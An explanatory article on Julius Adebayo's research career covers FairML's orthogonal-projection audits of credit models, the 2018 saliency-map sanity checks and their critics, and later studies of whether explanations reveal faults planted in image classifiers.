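# Julius Adebayo's career, from MIT and Google Brain to Guide Labs

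## Master's study at MIT and FairML, a tool for auditing black-box models

Julius Adebayo is a machine learning researcher who studies whether people can find out why an AI model gave a particular answer, and how far they should trust the available explanations. Adebayo cofounded Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be easier to inspect. In a Google interview (2017), Adebayo described growing up in Nigeria, coming to the United States for college, and drifting from mechanical engineering towards machine learning near the end of the degree.

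| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering, Brigham Young University |
| 2016 | Two master's degrees at MIT: technology and policy, and electrical engineering and computer science |
| By March 2017 | Research engineer at Fast Forward Labs, an applied machine learning group |
| By December 2017 | Google AI residency, with the Google Brain team |
| 2022 | PhD in computer science, MIT |
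| 2022–2023 | Postdoctoral researcher at Prescient Design, part of the biotechnology company Genentech |
| Today | Cofounder of Guide Labs |

The employers are those Adebayo lists on a personal website. MIT News dates the first master's degree to 2015, but MIT's library record for the master's thesis, Adebayo's *FairML* (2016), lists that single thesis for both degrees and dates both to 2016. The thesis's title page matches the library record. The library dates the doctoral thesis, Adebayo's *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), to September 2022.

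### Black boxes and two ways to explain them

A black-box model is one whose outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot readily follow. In the master's thesis, Adebayo gives two reasons why accurate models are often black boxes. Many combine the outputs of a lot of smaller models, which makes it hard to tell what the combined model responds to. Neural networks put their inputs through repeated non-linear transformations, until nothing inside the model clearly corresponds to a person's age or income.

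The thesis opens with an invented bank that decides on loans using a ten-layer neural network with one million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Rejected applicants complain of discrimination, and an analyst at a federal agency, who knows little about neural networks, has to find out whether they are right. The best method would be an experiment in which the analyst sends the bank pairs of applications that differ only in gender or race and compares the results. But such experiments are expensive, easy to get wrong and sometimes impossible.

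There are two ways to explain a model's behaviour. A separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation after training, or the model can be interpretable by design, meaning that its architecture and training are intended to make the reasons for its outputs readable from the start. FairML uses the post-hoc approach, which suits an outside auditor who has to work with whatever model the bank already runs. The drawback is that the explanation may look plausible to a person without being faithful, the term researchers use for an explanation that reflects what the model actually computes. Adebayo later tested post-hoc methods for his doctorate, found many of them inadequate, and then took the other approach at Guide Labs. On its profile page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company calls today's large models "largely inscrutable" and offers interpretable ones instead.

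### A law class and the gaps in credit law

FairML grew out of a course on law and computing that Adebayo took in spring 2015 from Daniel Weitzner, a former White House technology official, and the computer scientist Hal Abelson. MIT ran the course jointly with Georgetown's law school, and The Hoya reported at the launch that David Vladeck and Alvaro Bedoya taught the Georgetown half. According to Caruso's *Legal Code*, the course a few years later had two law students and two engineers spend the semester drafting a bill together, then defend it in Washington before a panel that at times included senators and federal trade commissioners.

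Adebayo says the final paper for that class led to the question behind the thesis, and much of the legal chapter comes from the same project. Lalana Kagal, a research scientist at MIT's computer science laboratory, supervised the thesis with Abelson and Alex "Sandy" Pentland of the MIT Media Lab.

The legal argument concerns two American statutes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets consumers see the data in their credit reports and correct errors, but it leaves them to find the errors and gives them no right to know how a scoring tool weighs the data. Adebayo thinks this arrangement fails when a score depends on thousands of facts, though it may be tolerable when there are only a handful. He would make the companies that do the scoring responsible for accuracy. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, forbid lenders to discriminate by race,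 sex, religion and other characteristics, but do not clearly cover a firm that builds the scoring tool but does not lend. Adebayo's remedies include making developers disclose their most significant variables and having the government pay for auditing platforms like FairML.

Adebayo also wrote a law review article, *Credit Scoring in the Era of Big Data*, with Mikella Hurley, whom he thanks in his thesis for help with the law. They worry about tools that score people by where they shop or whom they know online, because an algorithm can combine innocent-looking facts into a proxy for race or gender. They also drafted model legislation, which a later Vanderbilt law note, *Current Regulatory Challenges in Consumer Credit Scoring Using Alternative Data-Driven Methodologies*, proposes to extend.

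Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can still be unlawful because of its unequal results. A common rule of thumb flags a policy when one group's success rate falls below 80 percent of another's. Adebayo objects that this rule is based only on a model's outputs. Unequal outcomes can arise without discrimination, he argues, and a model rigged to favour a minority might still show a gap. For this reason, FairML, the tool in his thesis, measures how heavily a model relies on each of its inputs.

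Federal enforcement has since moved away from disparate impact. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had dropped such claims, in line with other agencies. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reported that two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in October for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B. The analyst in Adebayo's opening example works at one of these two agencies.

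### How FairML takes an input out of the data

FairML produces feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input mattered to the model's output. It computes them over a whole dataset, not for one applicant at a time. Suppose a model predicts house prices from the number of windows and the floor area. The auditor measures the model's accuracy, removes all information about windows from the data, and measures again. The size of the change is the score for windows. The auditor then does the same for floor area.

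The hard part is removing an input completely, because other inputs carry some of the same information. If an auditor deletes the windows column, the model can still roughly estimate the number of windows from the floor area, since bigger houses have more windows. Loan data have many such overlaps, because age, income, education and employment are all correlated. If an auditor deletes one of them, the model can recover much of it from the others, so the deleted input looks less important than it is.

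Adebayo's answer has the name Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection. It deletes the column and also subtracts, from every column that stays, the part that runs parallel to the deleted one. Treat each column as a vector with one entry per person. If x_i is the column to remove and x_j is one that stays, the replacement for x_j is

x* = x_j − (x_j·x_i / x_i·x_i) x_i

where the dot means multiplying two columns entry by entry and adding up the results. Take three people, with x_i = (1,1,0) and x_j = (2,0,1). Then x_j·x_i = 2 and x_i·x_i = 2, so the fraction is 1 and x* = (2,0,1) − (1,1,0) = (1,−1,1). The dot product of x* with x_i is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The two columns are now orthogonal, or perpendicular, and x* has no component left along x_i.

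(The thesis puts the condition for safe deletion slightly wrong. Adebayo writes that deleting a column would do if the columns were linearly independent. The two in the example are linearly independent, since neither is a multiple of the other, and they overlap anyway. Deletion is safe when they are already orthogonal.)

The projection removes only linear dependence. For example, the column (−1,0,1) and the column of its squares, (1,0,1), have a dot product of zero, so the formula changes nothing, even though the second column can be computed from the first. Adebayo acknowledges this limit and works around it by adding transformed copies of the inputs, such as powers, logarithms and sines, along with products of pairs of inputs. The thesis leaves open whether age itself matters to the model if some transformation of age does.

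Another drawback is that the new column can contain impossible values. In the small example, it contains a −1, though the old column had no negative entries. If the column counted an applicant's children, the model would be scoring someone with −1 children, and a non-linear model may behave oddly on such data.

FairML averages the projection score with scores from three established methods: mRMR, which favours inputs strongly related to the output but only weakly to one another; LASSO, a regression that shrinks the weights of weak inputs to zero; and random forests, which are large collections of decision trees.

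### What the simulations tested

To check the rankings, Adebayo generated more than 10,000 artificial models whose true rankings were known. Each was a weighted sum of 20 inputs, with up to ten irrelevant inputs mixed in and varying amounts of random noise added. The weights gave the correct order of importance, and Adebayo used rank correlation to measure how closely each method's ranking matched it.

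The combined ranking recovered the true order with no noise and stayed almost exact at low and medium noise. At high noise all four methods got worse, though LASSO held up slightly better than the rest, and the plain average no longer improved on the methods it combined.

The main result is that the projection method did about 15 percent better when the auditor could feed altered data to the real model and observe its outputs. Often the auditor has only a table of past inputs and outputs, and has to train a stand-in model on that table and examine the stand-in instead. *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models* (Adebayo and Kagal, 2016), a workshop paper from the same year, explains that access to the real model helps because nothing guarantees that a stand-in represents the original well.

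These were easy conditions, though. The artificial models were all linear, which is where the projection works best. Adebayo also drew every input independently, so there was hardly any of the overlap between columns that the method is meant to remove. The 15 percent is evidence for the value of access, but it is very little evidence about whether projection beats simple deletion on real data, where columns overlap.

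### Two bank models

The real data came from a large European bank and covered 400,000 customers, with the credit limit and probability of default that the bank's models had assigned to each. Adebayo had the inputs and outputs but could not query the models. The gender discrimination complaint that frames the audit is hypothetical.

The combined ranking put income, age and assets at the top for the credit limit, and income, a college education and age at the top for default. Gender came last in both. Adebayo concludes that an analyst with these results "will ultimately absolve the bank of any wrongdoings".

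That conclusion is premature, partly because of how the audit coded gender. The charts show separate columns for male and female. Anyone with a 1 in one column has a 0 in the other, so the dot product of the two is zero, and the printed formula leaves the female column unchanged when the auditor removes the male one. The female column still records everyone's gender. Subtracting each column's average first would fix this. The printed algorithm has no such step, though the software may have included one. A similar problem may affect mRMR, which gave gender a large negative score in the default model. That method lowers an input's score for duplicating another, and the male and female columns contain the same information.

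LASSO and random forests, which do not use the projection, also gave gender low scores, so the bank's models probably did not depend much on gender directly. It is harder to tell from these charts whether they depended on it through some combination of marital status, employment and income.

### A stand-in for COMPAS

In March 2017, Adebayo, by then at Fast Forward Labs, presented FairML as a free software library. This version keeps the column under study, so the model still receives the number of inputs it expects, but perturbs it and makes the other columns orthogonal to it. The announcement, Fast Forward Labs' *FairML* (2017), includes an audit on a subject of public debate at the time.

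COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, and courts in several American states used it in bail and sentencing decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had collected the scores of about 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The formula was secret, so Adebayo trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to reproduce the scores from ProPublica's data, then audited that model.

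The number of prior offences was the most important input in the audit, at 0.36. Being African American was second and reoffending within two years was a close third, both at 0.23 after rounding. In ProPublica's regression, race had ranked below several other factors. Adebayo took the difference as a sign that correlated inputs had hidden part of race's effect, and concluded that the audit strengthened ProPublica's case.

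The audit applies only to the stand-in, so it cannot establish whether COMPAS itself uses race. The stand-in had race as an input because ProPublica had recorded it. It also had an input that COMPAS could not have had, which was whether the defendant reoffended in the two years after scoring. Adebayo reports that more complicated stand-ins gave consistent results. This offers some reassurance about the choice of regression, but not about how closely any stand-in matches COMPAS's missing formula. He acknowledges in the post that firm conclusions would require access to COMPAS.

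### Reliance on an input and fairness

Even with full access and exactly correct scores, an auditor might not be able to settle whether a model is fair. Adebayo's answer in the thesis is "it depends". He describes fairness as "context dependent and in the eye of the beholder", and says it requires human judgement in each case.

The thesis examines one formal definition of fairness, statistical parity, which requires that a protected group and everyone else have nearly the same chance of a favourable decision. Adebayo does not adopt it, citing objections from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues. A lender could satisfy parity by deliberately approving unqualified members of a group, then use their defaults to justify rejecting the group later.

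In the thesis version of FairML, a score is the absolute size of a change in performance, so a high score for gender shows that the model uses gender but not which gender it favours. A low score can also mislead. Adebayo gives the example of a bank that defines creditworthiness by neighbourhood income. Reliable borrowers from poor areas lose out because of how the target is defined, and ranking the inputs will not reveal this. Adebayo therefore wanted a fuller version of FairML to examine the training data too and map how the inputs depend on one another, but the thesis only sketches that part.

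By the end of 2017, Adebayo was at Google Brain, assessing explanation methods for neural networks. Adebayo told Google's interviewer about arriving there sceptical of deep learning, because models with so many parameters can be made to fit almost anything.

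## Google Brain and the sanity checks for saliency maps

Adebayo's residency was a 12-month programme for people starting out in machine learning research. The programme began in 2016, when 27 people joined what was then the Google Brain Residency, according to Google Research's *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program* (2018). Adebayo had been hearing about deep learning every day at a start-up, and told Google's interviewer that the programme seemed a way to reach the front of the field as fast as possible.

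Been Kim, a research scientist at Google Brain, co-wrote all the residency papers discussed here. According to *Been Kim*, a 2018 Stanford Law School biography, Kim was then working on ways to interpret trained models. Adebayo and Kim wrote the main paper with Justin Gilmer, Michael Muelly and Ian Goodfellow of Google, and Moritz Hardt of Google and the University of California, Berkeley.

Adebayo and his colleagues could not check explanations for accuracy directly, because nobody knows which pixels a large network relied on. Instead, they changed the network or its data in a known way and checked whether the explanation changed when it should.

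### How the saliency maps work

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a picture that highlights the pixels said to matter. The simplest kind uses the gradient. In the slides *Interpretability for philosophical and skeptical minds*, Kim describes this as imagining a small change to one pixel, seeing how much the prediction changes, and doing the same for every pixel. If S(x) is the network's score for one class on the image x, the map is ∂S/∂x.

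Gradient maps look noisy, and researchers came up with many variants that give cleaner pictures:

- Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value, which gives x ⊙ ∂S/∂x. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
- Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, often a black image, and fades in the real image step by step. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.
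- Guided Backpropagation alters how the computer works out the gradient, which it does backwards from the output, layer by layer. Many networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. At each of these units, Guided Backpropagation throws away any negative gradient.
- GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids Aᵏ, each recording where some pattern occurs in the image. It averages ∂S/∂Aᵏ over each grid to get a weight αₖ, and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
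- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, which adds fine detail.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps.

Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that the people who proposed these methods had judged them by looking at the pictures.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and six colleagues, including Adebayo and Kim, tested saliency methods with a change that should not affect their maps. They subtracted 1 from every pixel of MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the shift exactly. For example, a neuron with weight 2, bias 1 and input 3 has a total of 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. If the input drops to 2 and the bias rises to 3, the total is still 7. The gradient is 2 both times, but gradient-times-input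 drops from 6 to 4. In the full experiment, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the original and adjusted networks, while gradient-times-input did not. The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline. With a black baseline, the maps stayed the same under the uniform shift, but when the team shifted the images by a pattern of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the map.

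### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers. The weights contain everything the network has learned, so replacing them should greatly affect its saliency maps. If a map stays the same, it is no use for finding out what the network learned or for finding a fault in it.

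The model parameter randomisation test has two versions. In the cascading version, the researchers randomise the top layer, then the top two, and so on down to the bottom, comparing the new saliency map with the original at each step. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomise a single layer and leave the others unchanged, which helps to show which layers a map depends on.

For most of the tests on photographs, the team used Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photo collection, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one an ordinary multi-layer perceptron, on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They compared maps in four ways:

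- Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- The same correlation with the signs kept.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges in each map.

They used the last two only on ImageNet, since both suit natural photographs.

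Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps did not change, however much of the network the team randomised. In an example in the appendix, the team trained another network, Inception v4, to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network is virtually indistinguishable from the map for one with completely random weights.

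GradCAM passed, but that result depends on the similarity measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. In the main example, a photo of a junco (a small bird), the bird's outline was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of the network. The maps also scored as similar on SSIM, HOG and rank correlation without signs. But when the team kept the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class, rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

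### Why the bird is still there

A four-pixel image shows the cause. Let the image be x = (0,0,5,4), with two black pixels and two bright ones, and let the model be a weighted sum, whose gradient is its weights. If the trained weights are (2,−3,1,−2), gradient-times-input gives (0,0,5,−8). Replacing them with the random weights (−1,4,−2,1) gives (0,0,−10,4). The same two pixels have nonzero scores, because a black pixel gives zero whatever its weight. Both signs have flipped, but this is not visible in a picture that shows only the size of each score. The plain gradient changes at all four pixels.

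Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives exactly the same numbers here. (The paper's own formula for this case has an extra factor of one half. It can't be right, because the scores should add up to the model's output, here 5 − 8 = −3, but the slip makes no difference to the pictures.)

The example also shows that the measured similarity depends heavily on how the maps are compared. If signs are ignored, the rank correlation between the two maps is 0.78, but all of that agreement comes from the black pixels, since the two bright ones swap places in the ranking.

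Two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly, had raised this objection before the NeurIPS paper came out. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who worked elsewhere in Google, replied in *A Note about* that the similarity came from two choices in the analysis. Adebayo's team had ignored the signs of the pixel scores and had included black pixels, which integrated gradients always scores at zero and which make up nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original scores and those computed with a random output layer fell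 to about 0.4, roughly the same as when one image is multiplied by two unrelated random vectors. When they kept the signs and included every pixel, it fell to zero.

Sundararajan and Taly were right about the numbers, and the NeurIPS paper reports rank correlations both with and without signs. But they looked only at integrated gradients on MNIST, and said they were not showing such explanations to be trustworthy. They also agreed that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and recommended drawing positive and negative scores separately. By the time of the NeurIPS paper, the criticism of integrated gradients had become narrower and easier to defend: someone looking at the usual picture may not notice that the network behind it is random.

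### Training on shuffled labels

For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7. They then trained a new network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 percent of those images. Large networks can do this by memorising each image, but on new images the network does no better than guessing, because there was no real relationship to learn. The team compared this network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation stayed the same as with the true diagnoses, it could not have been explaining the relationship between scan and diagnosis.

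They ran this test on the two small networks, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and GradCAM maps broke up into disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. In integrated gradients and gradient-times-input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. An analyst could mistake any of these last maps for a reasonable explanation from a working model.

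### The comparison with edge detectors

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, and it needs no model or training data. The team compared its output with several saliency maps and found them strikingly similar. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods whose maps barely changed under randomisation.

The edges in a photo of a bird are mostly the edges of the bird, so a map of them highlights what a person already thinks is important. This helps explain why unfaithful maps are persuasive. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" warns of confirmation bias in such cases.

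The team also worked out why a saliency map might show edges even when the network has learned nothing. They analyzed a network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, passes the results through ReLU units, and adds up the outputs. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are switched on. In a flat patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even when the filter is random. For deeper networks, they suggest only that something similar may happen.

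### How much a failed test proves

Adebayo and his co-authors end the paper by hoping it will be a step toward stricter evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". But in their list of findings, they call the methods that failed "incapable" of supporting tasks that need explanations faithful to the model or the data. Critics have mostly challenged this stronger claim.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network's map may well highlight the digit, as a good map of a trained network should. The two maps then match even if the method is sound. ImageNet photos, which usually have one object in the middle, may have the same problem.

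So they built tasks in which a correct saliency map should look different from a random network's. In one, they pasted two small photos together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one. In another, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the change. The maps highlighted the object each network needed for its task.

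This refutes the idea that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the model. But on ordinary photos or X-rays, a user still could not tell a trained network from a random one by its map, so the method isn't safe there. The evidence also consists mainly of example pictures from a few artificial tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation pass the test on suitable tasks, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

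Another defence is that a map unaffected by the prediction may still show features the network could have used. Kim answers with an example of four tissue samples in which the map always highlights a dotty texture. That explanation seems reasonable if the network classifies all four as cancer, but the same dots cannot explain why it would classify two as cancer and two as healthy.

### How much a pass proves

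A saliency method can be made to pass the sanity checks fairly easily. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a gradient-times-input map for every possible label and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep the chosen label's score if it is positive and the highest of any label's, or negative and the lowest. They set all other scores to zero.

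With random weights no label has an advantage, so with ImageNet's 1,000 labels the chosen one wins only a pixel or two in every thousand. The map goes almost blank as soon as the top layer is random, and the method passes the test. In a trained network, the predicted label scores much higher than its rivals, and Gupta and Arora give a simplified mathematical argument that it should keep enough pixels for a sensible map. But the competition rule makes the method pass almost automatically, so passing is little evidence that the trained network's map is accurate. To support the map's accuracy, Gupta and Arora rely largely on how the maps look, which is the kind of evidence the 2018 paper warned against. They also call for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

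Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic weakness. A method that produced new random noise every time would get an excellent score, because two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. They proved a version of this for SSIM. In the 2018 paper, Adebayo and his colleagues had already tested their measures on pairs of random masks and found similarities close to zero, but they took this as a sign that high values were meaningful. Gradients in ReLU networks behave rather like noise, so their good result may come partly from this noise rather than from faithfulness to the model.

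Their other objection is to the cascading order. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the maps is correct. This is a good argument about the early stages of the cascade, but it can't explain the bone X-ray, where every weight was random.

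Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which blurs the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's confidence falls. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, the opposite of what the sanity checks would suggest. Binder's team concluded that nobody should choose or reject a method based on randomisation tests alone.

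Tests of this type also have problems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined measures that alter pixels and record the change in output. They found that the scores could vary a lot between images and depended on details such as whether a pixel was replaced with an average colour or a random one. Different measures did not seem to capture the same thing. The occlusion result is therefore a reason to doubt the 2018 ranking, but it does not show that the opposite ranking is correct.

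In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the randomisation test. One version randomises the network's layers from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that noisy methods lose their advantage. Gradient-based methods did worse, which is consistent with Binder's argument. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

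The other version uses entropy to measure how disordered the scores in a map are. It checks how much that disorder rises when the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing the maps themselves. Across ten methods and several networks, no method was consistently the best.

### The tests in 2026

Researchers still run the randomisation tests, usually as one check among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, treats passing them as necessary but not sufficient for a method to count as an explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and acknowledges its flaws. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's work, but keeps HOG and rank correlation without signs. This only partly fixes the problem, because unrelated noise also scores well on those measures.

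The choice of measure can still reverse a result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a medical image classifier with built-in explanation maps. The maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what would be expected by chance. The cosine similarity was high because the maps were smooth and positive everywhere, as it would be for any two such maps.

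*FedXCrop* (November 2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied the cascading test to 40 images from apple classes. With only the classifier layer randomized, rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for GradCAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad, and the study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. With the whole network randomized, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.26. The large difference appears only while the lower layers are intact, when, according to Binder's argument, a faithful map may stay similar.

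## Doctoral tests of explanations and concept-based models at Genentech

The randomisation tests from Google show whether a saliency map depends on the model, but a map that passes can still be no help to someone looking for a fault in the model. Adebayo studied this problem in a doctorate at MIT. Adebayo's website lists Hal Abelson, who had helped supervise the master's thesis, as the adviser and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as a supporter.

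### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, presented at NeurIPS, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put known faults into image classifiers and checked whether 15 feature attribution methods revealed them. There were four kinds of fault:

- **Spurious background.** A spurious signal is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The team pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network could then tell sky from bamboo 97 percent of the time in pictures with no animals at all.
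- **Wrong labels.** They swapped the labels of 10 percent of the training images.
- **Lost weights.** They repeated the 2018 test that randomises a trained network from the top layer down.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet photos.

The attributions clearly revealed only the background, and even there the evidence is uneven. The team compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the whole background. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored below 0.08. Every method scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, which the team built from the method's own map of the background without the animal. A method that only traces edges could also match this reference, because the background has the same edges in both pictures.

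For mislabelled images, the maps looked similar whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one, with SSIM between 0.73 and 0.99. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and similar methods again barely changed when the weights in the upper layers were randomized. For clothing images, gradient maps from a network trained on digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, although the two networks' maps ranked the pixels in unrelated orders.

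The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photos of dogs with the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, lost weights or unfamiliar inputs, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about the model with the spurious background, although this was the bug that the maps revealed best. Most said the map did not highlight what they expected, and the median ratings were 2 or 3, but some still recommended the model.

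Many people can recognise dog breeds, so they can easily spot a wrong prediction. Adebayo and his co-authors acknowledge that people might rely more on the maps in a task they know nothing about.

### When the user does not know what to look for

In these experiments, the researchers knew which signal they had planted. An engineer checking a real model usually does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and has no idea that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They tested three types of explanation:

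- Feature attribution, using gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.
- Concept activation, using a method called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, such as the wrist, and trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal activity on them from its activity on other images. This gives a direction inside the network, and the TCAV score measures how sensitive a prediction is to movement along it.
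- Training point ranking, which lists the training images that most affected a prediction. The obvious way to find them is to remove each image, retrain, and see how the error changes. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

The planted signals were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The team added one signal to the training images of a single class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty, and did the same with knee X-rays and dog photos. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. If more than 85 percent switched to the class trained with that signal, they called the model spurious. For a model to count as normal, fewer than 10 percent could switch for any signal.

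They then made three main comparisons, measuring the similarity of attribution maps with SSIM. The first was between the spurious model's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that marks only the tag. The second was between the two models' maps of a clean image, where a high score means that a user would see nothing unusual. The third was between their maps of a tagged image, where a high score means that a normal model may look as if it relies on the tag.

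On the hand X-rays, gradients scored 0.65, 0.37 and 0.51, and Guided Backpropagation scored 0.81, 0.75 and 0.68. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, was the best method for revealing a known tag, but also the most likely to hide an unknown one or raise a false alarm. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers were looking for it.

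TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, but not the blur. Its scores for ordinary clinical concepts did not detectably differ between normal and spurious models. Training point ranking could expose a signal if the user started from a test image that contained it.

In each case, the user must already suspect a specific problem. Attribution requires an image with the tag, and the user must ask about the class tied to it. TCAV requires a collection of tagged images. An engineer who has only clean X-rays, or who doesn't think to test for blur, gets explanations that look normal.

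The second comparison is harder to interpret than the paper suggests. On the team's own scale, 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the two models' gradient maps differed. But in practice an engineer has one model and nothing to compare it with, and two normal models may also produce different maps. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a score that is comparable across types of explanation, and concludes more hopefully that some post-hoc explanations may be effective against unknown signals. Both conclusions could be true, since a map can contain a trace of the fault that a person would not recognise.

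Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran another study, with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Everyone rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5, and a control condition showed only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
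|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV made people doubt it, but not enough to stop it from going on sale. People using either one rated it a point below the normal model, while people who saw only predictions gave both models a 4.

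### How far the results carry over

Planted faults are useful because the researchers know the right answer, but they are simpler than many real ones. Each signal here marked one class almost perfectly and occupied a known part of the image, whereas a real model may rely on several weak cues at once. A method that misses a blur strong enough to change most predictions will probably miss a fainter one too, so the failures should carry over to real faults better than the successes. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns more generally that such evaluations might not transfer to real-world use.

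Real users may also have advantages that the participants lacked. A radiologist may already distrust hospital tags, and an engineer can try several tools and investigate anything odd. *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022) recommends interactive interfaces with diverse explanations, which Adebayo's studies did not test.

All of Adebayo's experiments here used image classifiers. The 2022 paper cites a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues, in which an attribution method's success depended on the task, the signal and the dataset. Adebayo's results apply even less directly to models that write text, whose output is not a single label. They are a reason to test explanations of such models, but not evidence that those explanations fail.

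### Repairing models and tracing their errors

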